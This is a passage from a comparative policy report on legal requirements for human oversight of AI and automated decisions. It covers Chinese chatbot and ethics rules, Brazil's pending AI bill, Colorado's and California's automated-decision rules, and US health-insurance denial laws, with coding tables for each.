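A compulsory takeover has practical drawbacks. Suppose an app has 200,000 conversations a day and one in 2,000 mentions suicide (the figures are invented). The provider would need people to handle 100 crises a day, at all hours, and an operator without training could make things worse. A relative may know the user well and live nearby, but some users turn to a chatbot because they cannot talk to their family. Both versions depend on the system detecting the danger, and only the draft guaranteed that the user would then talk to a person.

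The final version requires less oversight than the draft but sets stronger penalties. The draft let regulators warn a provider, order corrections and suspend its service. Under the final version, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a provider that refuses to correct a breach, or commits a serious one, can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. If the breach harms someone's life or health, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan (up to about $30,000). These fines apply where other laws set no penalty.

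The measures, in force since 15 July 2026, cover only services that offer continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins lists customer service, work assistants and education among the exclusions. Article 13 therefore does not protect a desperate debtor who writes to a bank's customer-service chatbot.

### Ethics committees and AI agents

Ten government departments announced measures on ethics review on 3 April 2026 that deal with human control at an earlier stage. According to Geopolitechs' translation, companies, universities and other bodies must set up an ethics committee if their AI work raises ethical risks. For an ordinary review, at least five members must meet and the committee must decide within 30 days. The committee examines, among other things, whether users can "control, guide, and intervene in" the system's basic operation.

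Highly autonomous decision systems that involve safety or health risks need a second review by experts whom the authorities convene. They may not need this review if another approval procedure already covers ethics. After approval, the committee must generally recheck these projects at least every six months.

A committee can therefore reject a system that users could not control, but the measures do not require it to do so. The committee reviews the project and does not monitor individual decisions. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls the document a "trial guideline", but its wording is stronger than that. It obliges organisations to set up committees and refers violations to the penalties in laws on cybersecurity, data and science.

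The government's policy on AI agents, published on 8 May 2026, has less legal force. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) translates the document, which calls for clear boundaries between decisions reserved for the user, decisions that need the user's authorisation and decisions an agent may take alone. Under the policy, users should keep the final say over what the agent does autonomously. For example, a travel-booking agent might compare flights alone but ask before paying. This resembles what Jeong proposed in South Korea, but the Chinese document does not specify which actions belong in each group, and it contains no penalties.

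This policy also protects the person who uses the agent. If a bank has an agent screen loan applications, the bank, as the user, keeps the right to make the final decision. The policy doesn't give the applicant a right to a human decision.

China's broadest text on human oversight is voluntary. In May 2026 the national standards committee for cybersecurity released ethics guidelines for AI applications, which Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft. According to the World Internet Conference (2026), the guidelines recommend that organisations keep "human judgment, supervision, intervention and correction" in key processes and build in means of human control and emergency response. The committee describes the guidelines as a reference document, so companies are not legally required to follow them.

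### Evidence from four Chinese provisions

The table covers the general provisions that have binding force and come closest to human oversight.

| Item | Refusing automated decisions, Article 24 | Recommendation algorithms, Article 11 | Human-like chatbots, Article 13 | Ethics review, Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Binding once the person objects | Binding | Binding; the provider chooses the measures | Review is binding; user control is one of several criteria |
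| Scope | Decisions with a major effect on a person; public and private bodies | Services that recommend content | Emotional companion services for the public | AI research and development that raises ethical risks |
| Timing | After the person objects | During operation | During the conversation | Before the project starts, with later checks |
| Power | The person can refuse the decision; no powers specified for a reviewer | Changing what the service displays | Intervention, without human takeover | Users can control, guide and intervene |
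| Capability | Not specified | Not specified | Content staff in proportion to the service | Expert committee; nothing on the users who intervene |
| Enforcement | Up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover; private lawsuits | Penalties under other laws and rules | Up to 200,000 yuan; suspension of the service | Penalties under other laws |

The chatbot column is the most doubtful, because Article 13 does not require the provider to have a person intervene. A coder who counts only rules that require human intervention would leave the column out, but would have graded the draft as supervision during operation, with a person who could take over the conversation. Article 24 has the strongest penalties of the four, but whether a person reviews the decision depends on whether the applicant objects and how the company responds.

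## What would Brazil's AI bill require?

Brazil's AI bill would require human supervision of high-risk systems and give the people they affect a right to have a person review the result. The Senate passed Bill 2338/2023 on 10 December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies must still approve it, so neither rule is in force. Brazil's current data protection law entitles people to a review of an automated decision but allows a machine to carry it out.

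### A review without a human reviewer

Article 20 of Brazil's data protection law, Law 13,709 of 14 August 2018, covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and affect a person's interests. It expressly includes decisions that define someone's credit, consumer or professional profile. As first enacted, the article let people request a review "by a natural person".

In December 2018 the president deleted those words through a provisional measure, a decree that has the force of law immediately but needs confirmation by Congress. When Congress turned the measure into Law 13,853 of 8 July 2019, it added a paragraph that would have restored the human reviewer. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the paragraph, arguing in his veto message that human review of every automated decision would make many start-ups' business models unworkable and reduce the supply of credit. Congress let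 the veto stand. The data protection law took effect only in September 2020, so the version with a human reviewer never applied.

Suppose a São Paulo bank's scoring system refuses a woman a loan. She can demand a review, but the bank can conduct it by rerunning the same system on her corrected data. That would correct for a data error, such as a debt recorded twice, but would repeat any mistake in the model. She can also ask for the criteria behind the decision. If the bank withholds them as a trade secret, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination.

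### What the Senate passed

Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced the AI bill in 2023, and Covington's *Key votes expected on Brazil's artificial intelligence legal framework* (2024) describes it as modelled on the EU AI Act. Senator Eduardo Gomes, the rapporteur, then rewrote it several times. The rights chapter already had its final content in the draft of 28 November 2024, which Gomes put to the Senate's AI committee in *Complementação de Voto*. Zanatta and Rielli found no changes to that chapter in the version the committee approved a week later (*The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, 2024). The full Senate then adjusted only the wording of Article 44 before passing the bill, according to the Senado Federal's official record, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023).

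Article 6 gives people affected by a high-risk system the right to an explanation of its decision, recommendation or prediction, the right to contest it and ask for a review, and the right to human review of decisions. The right to human review depends on "the context, the risk and the state of the art" of the technology. A developer could try to argue that human review of its product is not yet technically feasible, but it would still have to take effective and proportionate measures. The bill doesn't set a deadline for the review or qualifications for the reviewer.

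The EU's AI Act gives applicants no such right to human review.

Supervision under Article 8 aims to prevent or minimise risks to people's rights and freedoms, both in normal use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. Supervisors should give priority to irreversible risks and effects, and must be able to "understand, interpret, decide and intervene", with details to follow in regulations.

The article implies a duty to supervise by listing the cases in which supervision "will not be required", but it does not state the duty directly or say who holds it. Article 17 partly fills this gap by making all "AI agents" responsible for respecting people's rights. The term covers developers, distributors and "applicators", who are roughly equivalent to deployers. A bank and its software supplier could still each argue that supervision was the other's job.

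The bill does not require supervision if it is provably impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but the firm must then put effective alternative measures in place. In the Portuguese text, "provably" qualifies only "impossible", so a firm that claims disproportionate effort may face a lighter burden of proof. Even so, this claim should seldom succeed. A recruitment platform that screens two million CVs a month could hardly have people read them all, but it could easily pay someone to watch rejection rates and pause the system. If regulators took supervision to mean checking each result, many more firms would qualify for the exception.

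Public bodies would have a firmer duty under Gomes's draft. When a high-risk system makes a decision that significantly affects a citizen, the public body would have to guarantee "facilitated and effective" human explanation and review by the competent official. Private companies that run public services would have the same duty. A public body would also have to stop using a system if an impact assessment finds risks that the body cannot eliminate or substantially reduce.

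### Would the bill protect a loan applicant?

The high-risk list has twelve entries, including recruitment and dismissal, student selection, access to essential services, medical diagnosis, criminal investigation and border control. Credit scoring is not on the list. CGI.br, the multi-stakeholder committee that steers internet policy in Brazil, asked the Chamber in early 2026 to add it. The committee pointed out that credit bureaus such as Serasa score the whole population, and that firms use the scores for mortgages, insurance and hiring.

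Without that change, the woman in São Paulo would have to argue that a loan is an "essential" private service. If she failed, she could rely only on Article 20, and the review it provides might be automated. The bill also lets regulators identify new high-risk uses, so they could add credit scoring later.

A system is not high-risk if it is an intermediary technology that does not influence the outcome, or if it performs a narrow procedural task. Having an officer sign off on a decision would therefore not exempt a ranking tool that influenced her. The bill is less strict in education, where it covers student selection only if the system is a "determining factor", so a university could try to avoid coverage by giving its admissions staff the final decision.

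During the drafting, a senator proposed removing AI systems used in courts from the high-risk list if a person supervised them. Gomes rejected the amendment because supervision does not necessarily make a system less risky, and operators may trust the system's results too much. Under South Korea's guideline, by contrast, careful human review can remove a system from the high-impact class for many uses.

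Firms would not have to check which risk class their systems are in. Under Article 12, they "may" carry out a preliminary risk assessment, and those that do would be rewarded. CGI.br wants the assessment to be compulsory, and calls the voluntary approach contradictory because the law's heavier duties all depend on the level of risk. Authorities could reclassify a system themselves only if they knew about it.

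The bill has a separate rule for police use of facial recognition. It bans real-time remote biometric identification in public places except for criminal investigations, searches for missing persons, serious crimes in progress and the recapture of fugitives. In these cases, the responsible official must review the system's inference, whereas the EU's rule requires two people to do so.

CGI.br cites a count of 495 active facial recognition projects in Brazilian public security, which could monitor some 87 million people. It proposes deleting the exceptions from the bill. If regulators later allow any, CGI.br recommends guaranteed human review, written reasons for each decision and an auditable record of the reviewer's actions. It also warns that the permitted uses are not expressly listed as high-risk, so the bill's main safeguards might not apply to them.

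### Weaker than the 2023 bill

Pacheco's original bill required more human oversight than the Senate's version. Article 5 of the Senado Federal's *PL 2338/2023* (2023) gave people a right to "human determination and participation" in AI decisions, whatever the system's level of risk. Article 11 required meaningful human involvement and a final human decision if the effects would be hard to reverse or could endanger life or physical safety. That was a form of prior approval, whereas the Senate's version only requires supervisors to prioritize irreversible effects.

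The original text also required that supervisors of high-risk systems be able to ignore, cancel or reverse a result and to interrupt the system, in wording close to Article 14 of the EU AI Act. The revised text replaced that list with four verbs, none of which clearly means "stop". It also added the exception for disproportionate effort.

Gomes said in November 2024 that the new text limited the right to human determination to high-risk AI and merged it into the rights to explanation, contestation and review. He presented the text as friendlier to innovation and further from Europe's precautionary approach. He also removed the requirement for firms to appoint an officer responsible for AI, so that they could organise their own governance. Support for training programmes replaced a proposal to guarantee human review of algorithmic decisions affecting workers' rights.

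In one change that helped the people affected, Gomes dropped "relevant legal effects" as a condition for the stronger rights. A rejected job applicant, for example, would only have to show that the system was high-risk.

Zanatta and Rielli welcomed the committee's text because they thought it still protected fundamental rights, although they thought the November draft had moved towards business interests. Their organisation, Data Privacy Brasil, helped draft the original and was campaigning for the bill to pass, so it had reason to defend the compromise. On human oversight alone, the Senate's text is weaker than the original.

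### Fines and lawsuits

Brownpipe's *Senado aprova marco regulatório para inteligência artificial no Brasil*, a summary of the Senate's vote, gives the maximum fine as 50 million reais or 2% of revenue. As in Brazil's data protection law, the limit is 2% of a firm's revenue, capped at 50 million reais for each breach. A software company with revenue of 100 million reais would risk a fine of up to 2 million. A bank with revenue of 50 billion would risk up to 50 million, or 0.1% of its revenue, whereas an uncapped 2% would be 1 billion. Under EU law, the maximum for large firms is a fixed amount or a percentage of revenue, whichever is higher.

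Authorities could also suspend a system, which might worry the bank more. Article 11 of the Senate's text would let people defend their rights in court, individually or collectively, so a consumer association could sue on behalf of thousands of rejected applicants.

### Evidence for the six items

| Item | Human supervision, Article 8 | Human review, Article 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Binding if enacted; alternatives allowed if supervision is impossible or disproportionate | Binding if enacted; depends on context, risk and the state of the art |
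| Scope | Twelve listed areas, public and private bodies; credit scoring not listed | Same |
| Timing | Not stated; "intervene" points to supervision during operation | After the decision; the person affected has to invoke the right |
| Power | Understand, interpret, decide and intervene; no express power to stop the system | Review, without express powers for the reviewer |
| Capability | Supervisors must be able to understand the system; no training or support required | Not specified |
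| Enforcement | Up to 2% of revenue, capped at 50 million reais; suspension; lawsuits | Same |

Coders are most likely to disagree about power under Article 8. One coder could read "intervene" to include switching the system off, while another could object that the drafters had an express power to interrupt available and left it out. Article 20 of the data protection law has no column because software can satisfy the right it grants, so it is not a human oversight mandate.

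### Waiting for the Chamber

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025, and the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, set up a special committee for it in April. On 9 June 2026 he postponed the vote. Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that the Chamber's text was still in preparation and that Motta wanted to talk to the Senate before going ahead. Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the deputy drafting that text, was still the rapporteur in late August, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026), but by then an election campaign was under way. The Chamber did not vote before the October elections, and the proposal was still a bill in early December 2026.

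Motta had a practical reason to seek agreement first. Any Chamber amendments go back to the Senate, which can accept or reject them, and the president can then veto individual provisions. Meanwhile, the Senate's version remained the only one either house had adopted.

A second government proposal, Bill 6237/2025, would put the data protection authority in charge of enforcing the AI rules in any sector without its own regulator. CGI.br says the executive proposed it to fix a possible constitutional defect in the Senate's bill, which originated in Congress.

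A separate consumer bill might give the loan applicant a right to human review sooner. In June 2026 the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a text that includes this right for automated decisions, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). It also contains rules on transparency, data deletion and audits for discrimination. Brazilian courts treat bank customers as consumers, so the right could cover credit decisions, which the AI bill's high-risk list omits. But the consumer bill is at a much earlier stage than the AI bill, which the full Senate has already approved.

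### Reading a bill beside laws in force

A coder can give the Senate's wording a text score, as long as they label it "proposed" and state which version they scored. The applied score would stay at 0 for some time even if the Chamber approved the bill now, because most of the rules would take effect within two years rather than immediately, according to Brownpipe.

Legislators often cut the most demanding clauses last, after drafts have attracted attention abroad, so comparing the text score of an unfinished bill with that of an enacted law tends to overstate the bill's strictness. Brazil's 2019 veto and China's final chatbot rules, for example, both removed a human role that an earlier text had contained. Anyone counting the countries that have adopted a human oversight mandate should leave out Bill 2338/2023 until it becomes law, and then code the enacted text afresh.

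## What do Colorado and California require for automated decisions?

From 1 January 2027, someone denied a job, loan or flat in Colorado partly because of an automated system can ask for a trained person to reconsider, as far as that is "commercially reasonable". From the same day, larger businesses in California that leave such decisions to a machine must let people opt out or appeal to a person, although an exception covers many hiring tools. Neither set of rules requires a person to review a decision before it takes effect.

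### How Colorado replaced its 2024 act

Colorado enacted its first law on AI in important decisions, Senate Bill 24-205, in May 2024. The legislature later postponed its start from February to June 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, about six weeks before the new start date, and the original never took effect.

The 2024 act required deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run a risk-management programme and assess each system's impact. The assessment had to describe how the deployer oversaw the system after launch, which was the closest the act came to requiring supervision during operation. Another law firm, Davis Polk, says the new law omits all three duties. The new law focuses instead on telling people when a system has influenced a decision about them, according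 to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires developers to give deployers instructions for monitoring a system and, where applicable, for human review. Deployers must keep records for three years, but the act doesn't require them to monitor anything. For example, a landlord whose screening tool began to refuse every applicant from one suburb would have no duty under the act to detect the pattern.

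Both laws let people ask for a person after an adverse decision. The two clauses differ as follows.

| | SB 24-205 (2024, never applied) | SB 26-189 (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | A Colorado resident affected by the decision | The same, and anyone whose access to an opportunity in Colorado is at stake |
| After what outcome | An adverse decision that a high-risk system made or was a substantial factor in making | A refusal, termination, material reduction or materially worse terms, if a system materially influenced the decision |
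| What they get | An appeal that allows for human review | Human review and reconsideration |
| What the reviewer must be able to do | Not specified | Approve, modify or override the decision, after training and with access to the evidence |
| Qualifier | "If technically feasible", and not if an appeal would be against the person's interests | "To the extent commercially reasonable" |

The old qualifier would have excused few employers or lenders, because a person can read almost any job application or loan file, so human review is nearly always technically feasible. The new qualifier lets a deployer take cost into account. A bank with 60 requests a month could hardly argue that 15 hours of an officer's time is unreasonable, but an online lender that rejects thousands of people for very small loans might be able to argue that review costs too much.

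The new clause is much stricter about the reviewer, though. Under the 2024 wording, an untrained clerk with no power to change a refusal could have looked at it and confirmed it. SB 26-189 requires the reviewer to consider the available relevant primary evidence, such as the CV behind a score, and not to "default to the system output". The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the system's purpose, its main limitations and the principal factors behind its output.

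Colorado's replacement law sets out a more detailed duty of human review than the original did, although businesses welcomed it as less demanding. The legislature removed most of what deployers had to do before and during a system's use, and specified what they must do after someone complains.

### When does a system "materially influence" a decision?

The right to review exists only if the system's output "materially influenced" the decision. Under SB 26-189, the output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. Clerical uses do not count, nor do tools that an individual uses only to summarise or organise information for human review. The test in the 2024 act was whether the output was capable of altering the outcome, which is easier to show than an actual effect.

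The act allows the attorney general to clarify this test, and his department, the Colorado Department of Law, proposed two versions in its August *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). Under the first, an output is excluded only if its impact is trivial or incidental, so a score would count even if other factors mattered more. Under the second, an output can be excluded if other, independent factors "played a significantly larger role" in the decision.

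Both versions presume that the system influenced the decision if the output concerns the individual, the decision-maker saw it or used it to screen what she saw, and it is consistent with the outcome. The deployer then has to show otherwise. Under the first version, the clearest evidence would be that a recruiter recorded her own judgement before she saw the score, or decided against the score. Under the second, the employer could show that the recruiter independently examined substantial other information, understood it, had the authority to decide and reached a result that fitted that information.

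The revised draft of 6 October adopted the second version. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, supported that choice but objected to the presumption. He argued that it confuses correlation with causation because it applies even when a trained reviewer reaches the same conclusion as the tool on independent grounds. As a result, he argued, employers will have to defend themselves more often the more accurate the tool is, and the incentive to have a person review decisions at all is weaker.

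The first half of that objection is right about the trigger, since a careful recruiter will often agree with a good tool. But a recruiter who never reads the CV will often agree with it too, and only the employer has the records that could distinguish the two, which is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the employer. The claim about incentives is weaker, because the second version accepts careful review as a rebuttal.

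The attorney general adopted final rules on 19 November, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters. As Staney quotes them, the rules presume that a system influenced a decision if it produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the deployer reviews that output "before or during the decision-making process". To rebut this presumption, an employer needs evidence of what else the recruiter looked at, how much time she had and whether she had the authority to disagree. Staney doubts that many hiring teams have ever written down what their review consists of.

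### What the rules add on human review

The statute leaves several practical questions open, such as how quickly a review must happen and whether the original decision-maker can conduct it. The attorney general first addressed them in the 11 August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026). He revised the text in October and again before adopting it, so the details here indicate the rules' general approach, but a firm would need to check each one against the final text.

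Under the August draft, the reviewer should, whenever feasible, be someone who did not make the original decision and does not work under the person who did. The reviewer must know the subject well enough to tell whether more evidence would help, and the deployer must protect the reviewer from retaliation and from pressure by senior managers. No ADMT may assist the reviewer. The deployer must confirm a request within 10 days, complete the review within 45 days, and give specific reasons. Where possible, it must suspend the adverse outcome during the review.

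What the reviewer examines depends on what seems to have gone wrong. In the draft's example, a property company declines to renew a tenant's lease because its system counted rental violations, including some that an investigation had cleared her of. Running the system again would be pointless because it lacks the result of the investigation, so the reviewer has to look at the tenant's evidence. If the data were right and the system seemed to have malfunctioned, the company could fix the system and repeat the decision.

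In a third example, which is much more favourable to deployers, a shop's system refuses a customer a store credit card and she asks for a review. The reviewer checks that the system worked properly, sees that her credit score was below the cut-off and confirms the refusal without examining the underlying evidence. The example is hard to reconcile with the statute, which requires a reviewer to consider the available primary evidence and not to default to the system's output.

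Under the draft, a deployer deciding whether a review is "commercially reasonable" must weigh seven factors, including the size and reversibility of the harm, the deployer's own size and the marginal cost of the review. The deployer bears the burden of proving that a review would be unreasonable. If a decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic human need, the draft presumes that a review is reasonable unless the deployer shows that it is impossible or could not change the outcome. The examples treat housing as such a need but leave open whether one lost job offer would qualify.

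Crenshaw complained that the October draft was still more prescriptive than the statute, which he said required only a trained reviewer with the authority to override the decision. He left out the statutory duties to consider primary evidence, to understand the output and not to default to it. His complaint is stronger against some of the rules' additions, because the statute contains no 45-day deadline, no suspension of the outcome and no ban on help from another automated tool. But the statute also orders the attorney general to "clarify and implement" the right to review, and that right would be of little use to most applicants without a deadline.

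Consumer groups thought the rules were too weak. In October, the Consumer Federation of America, Fairplay and the US privacy organisation EPIC filed joint comments that called the proposed rules a positive step but warned that deployers could use some provisions to evade their responsibilities. EPIC's counsel, Kara Williams, repeated the warning at the public hearing on 26 October. The test for material influence could allow such evasion, because an employer owes the applicant no notice, correction or review if it persuades the attorney general that other factors mattered significantly more than the score.

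### Penalties and the right to cure

Only the attorney general can enforce SB 26-189, and the act creates no new right for individuals to sue. It treats a breach as a deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, which allows civil penalties of up to $20,000 for each violation. An employer that ignored 50 requests for review could therefore face up to $1 million in penalties.

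If the attorney general thinks a company can correct a breach, he must notify it and give it 60 days to do so before going to court. He can skip this step if the company knowingly or repeatedly broke the law. This requirement expires on 1 January 2030. The 2024 act had no such waiting period, but it offered a defence to firms that found and fixed their own violations and followed a recognised risk-management framework.

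Curing a violation may help later applicants more than the one who complained. An employer that refused to review a rejection in March could wait for the attorney general's notice in August, then offer the review in September and pay nothing. By then, someone else could have been in the job for months.

The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the financial year 2026–27, assuming that enforcing the act would take 0.4 of a full-time post. Attorney General Phil Weiser has said that he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. His last permitted term ends in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to follow this policy. Crenshaw wanted a binding delay of at least a year, since a statement like Weiser's doesn't restrict later enforcement. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that banks and technology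 firms had also complained about the short time to prepare.

### The xAI lawsuit

In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued over the 2024 act, which the legislature repealed in May. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* on 8 October that the case was continuing and enforcement was suspended.

So far the suspension has made little practical difference to anyone seeking a review, because the old act never took effect and the new one covers only decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. The suspension would matter if it extended to the new act beyond that date. A challenge to the new act would need partly different arguments, because the new act drops the duty of care against discrimination. The attorney general kept writing rules while the case was open and adopted them in November, which suggests he expects someone to enforce them. For now, companies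 have to plan for 1 January despite the lawsuit and federal pressure on states to relax their AI laws.

### California's three-part test

California's ADMT regulations are part of its consumer privacy law, so they apply only to businesses that have annual revenue above about $28 million, process the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Colorado has no such limits and also covers non-profits (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

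The regulations deal with "significant decisions" about financial services, housing, education, employment and health care. Unlike Colorado's act, they do not extend to insurance or public benefits. They apply only if a system replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that the business uses its output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must:

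- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

If she does all three, the system is outside the regulations. Otherwise, the business is using ADMT and has to comply. A recruiter who understands the score and could overrule it, but never opens the CV, does not meet the test. Neither does one who reads everything carefully but needs a manager's permission to interview anyone below the cut-off.

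Like Article 22 of the GDPR, the regulations set a threshold for human involvement, but they also define involvement. A business that honestly meets the test will have given every applicant a real human decision. The weak point is proof, because the business judges for itself whether its staff meet the test. If it concludes that they do, it doesn't have to send applicants the notice that might have led them to question that conclusion.

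The technology trade group CCIA (2026) asked Colorado to tighten its test, correctly arguing that "non-de minimis factor" is a far lower threshold than California's. The second version of Colorado's test is closer to California's, because the evidence that rebuts its presumption largely matches what California requires of a reviewer, namely understanding, authority and examination of other information. But a Colorado employer starts with the presumption against it and must also show that the other information carried significantly more weight than the score. California requires no such comparison, so a recruiter there can rely heavily on the score if she really analyses it with the rest of the file.

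### The opt-out and the human appeal

A Californian business must tell people before using ADMT. The notice has to explain how the system works, what part a person plays in the decision, how to opt out and how the business will decide for people who opt out. People can later ask how the system processed their information and how the business used the result.

People can opt out before the decision is made. Anyone who does must get an alternative process, and because the regulations define ADMT by the absence of real human involvement, that process must include a person who meets the three-part test. The effect for them is close to prior approval. The opt-out helps only people who read the notice and suspect that a person would treat them better than the machine.

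A business can replace the opt-out with an appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output and must consider the information the person appealing submits. Many businesses will probably choose the appeal because it requires a reviewer only for people who object, while an opt-out requires a second process alongside the automated one for every decision.

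The regulations also contain exceptions that remove both. The most important one for job applicants covers a system that the employer uses solely to assess their ability to do the job, if it works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Zweifel-Keegan describes the same exception for admissions. An employer relying on the exception still has to give notice and answer requests for information, but applicants can't insist on human involvement.

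The California Privacy Protection Agency and the state's attorney general enforce the regulations. The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if it is intentional, before adjustments for inflation. Individuals can sue under the privacy law over certain data breaches but not over a business's failure to offer an appeal.

### One applicant and two recruiters

Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on Colorado's draft rules by the graduate student Kerry Thornhill, uses a hypothetical case to show why job applicants need specific reasons for a decision. A company's hiring tool gives an applicant for a payroll clerk job 41 points out of 100 because it finds four months of relevant experience and the job requires twelve. She actually has sixteen months, but the tool missed one of her previous jobs. If the company tells her only that it considered "employment information",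 she has nothing to check.

In the first version of the story, the recruiter glances at the score and rejects the applicant within five seconds. Under Colorado's law, the tool has clearly influenced the decision. The company should already have posted a notice about the tool, and within 30 days it must explain the decision, the tool's role and her rights. She can have the missing job added to her data and ask for a review. A trained person with the power to reverse the rejection must then look at her CV. The company could try to argue that this review is not commercially reasonable, but checking one file takes a few minutes.

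Delay is a bigger problem for her. If the company takes the full 30 days to give its explanation and the full 45 days that the August draft allows for a review, she could get her answer 75 days after the rejection, even if she requests the review on the day she receives the explanation. Suspending the outcome would mean keeping the job open, which most employers would say they can't do.

In California, the same recruiter fails the three-part test because she looked only at the score. The applicant gets advance notice and can later ask for her score and how the company used it. But if the tool assesses only her ability to do the job, the company may not have to offer an opt-out or an appeal. The applicant could argue that this exception should not apply because a tool that misses previous jobs does not work for its purpose. If the tool also predicts how long she would stay, the company would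 have trouble claiming that it assesses only ability. If the exception does not apply, she could have opted out beforehand or can appeal now, depending on which the company offers.

In the second version, the recruiter sees the same score but reads the whole file. She spots the missing job and corrects the omission, then rejects the applicant for never having used the payroll software that the post requires. If the recruiter also understands the score and has the authority to invite the applicant anyway, California's regulations don't cover the tool, and the company owes the applicant no notice, information or appeal under them.

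Colorado's presumption applies because the recruiter saw a low score and rejected the applicant. Her employer can rebut it if her notes show that she examined the CV and that the software requirement mattered much more than the score. The employer then has no duties to the applicant under the act. If she did the same work but wrote nothing down, the employer will struggle to prove it and should treat the tool as covered.

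| | Recruiter glances at the score | Recruiter examines the file |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Notice, explanation, correction, and human review if commercially reasonable | Same, unless the employer can prove that the score had little influence |
| California | Notice and information; opt-out or appeal, unless the hiring exception applies | Outside the regulations |

The careless rejection shows the larger difference between the two states. In Colorado, the applicant can have a person review her file, though the review is slow. California's notice is more detailed, so she may learn exactly how the machine rejected her, but she may still have no right to ask a person to reconsider.

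### Evidence for the six items

This report includes the repealed 2024 clause because its wording is needed to measure change over time. None of the three duties applied on 6 December 2026.

| Item | Colorado 2024, appeal | Colorado 2026, human review | California, opt-out or appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Binding "if technically feasible" | Binding "to the extent commercially reasonable" | Binding; the business can choose between the two, and exceptions remove both |
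| Scope | Eight areas, including legal services | Seven areas; businesses and non-profits; many insurers and health-care bodies exempt | Five areas; larger or data-heavy businesses only |
| Timing | After an adverse decision, on appeal | After an adverse decision, on request | Opt-out before the decision, or appeal after it |
| Power | Not specified | Approve, modify or override the decision | Overturn the decision on appeal |
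| Capability | Not specified | Training, authority and access to information; protection from pressure in the August draft | Ability to interpret the output; authority to change the decision |
| Enforcement | Up to $20,000 per violation; attorney general only | Same, with 60 days to cure in many cases | $2,500 or $7,500 per violation before inflation; no private lawsuits |

Scope is the hardest item to grade for Colorado. The 2026 act lists essential government services and public benefits among its areas, but it defines a deployer as a person "doing business in Colorado". A contractor that screens benefit claims for the state easily fits that definition. A state agency that screens the claims itself might argue that it is not doing business, and a coder who accepts that argument would record the duty as covering only private bodies.

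A coder should also record a human-involvement threshold for California, and probably for Colorado. Colorado's statutory test does not mention human involvement, but careful human review can still take a system outside the act. The appeal is the safer basis for coding timing in California, because a business that offers an appeal never has to let anyone opt out.

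## Where do US states require a person to make the decision?

US states mostly require a person to make the decision when a health insurer wants to refuse coverage for treatment or when a client is in psychotherapy. Since January 2025, California has allowed only licensed clinicians to deny coverage for care as medically unnecessary. At least eleven other states have since passed laws on AI in insurance denials, though some are less strict than California's. Utah is one of those states, but it is also testing AI systems that renew and even issue prescriptions, with doctors checking less of their work over time.

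### Who may refuse care in California

Health insurers often check whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it, a process called utilization review. Suppose a doctor requests 20 days of rehabilitation for a stroke patient, and the insurer's software predicts that 12 will be enough. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity, so the software may not cut the stay to 12 days. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues", must make that decision after considering the doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The insurer can refuse the other eight days if that professional concludes that 12 are enough.

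Before SB 1120, California law already barred any "individual" other than a competent clinician from denying care for medical reasons. An insurer could have argued that software is not an individual, and SB 1120 removes that argument.

The software can still collect records, compare a request with the insurer's criteria and recommend an outcome, provided that it uses the patient's own clinical information and does not rely solely on data about groups. It can probably also lawfully approve a request alone, though this is less clear. The ban covers only denials, delays and modifications. The next sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician, but it refers back to the older rule, which restricts who may deny or modify a request and not who may approve one.

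Insurers generally have five business days to decide, or 72 hours if the patient's health is under serious and imminent threat. When they refuse, they must give the patient's doctor the name and direct telephone number of the clinician responsible for the decision.

The Department of Managed Health Care enforces these rules against health plans. Its director can impose a penalty for each failure, and the department must check compliance during its regular on-site surveys. A plan that wilfully breaks the law commits a crime. The state's Insurance Commissioner can penalise the other insurers the act covers. The act does not set the amount of these penalties or give patients a new right to sue.

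### Insurance denials in other states

The mildest wording only forbids insurers from denying care solely on the basis of AI. Several states use this wording but also require a clinician to decide, so anyone classifying these laws has to read the whole statute. For example, one section of the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 77* (2025) prohibits AI from being the "sole basis" of a denial, and another requires a physician to make denials of prior authorisation. If someone other than a physician made the request, a clinician in the same or a similar specialty may decide.

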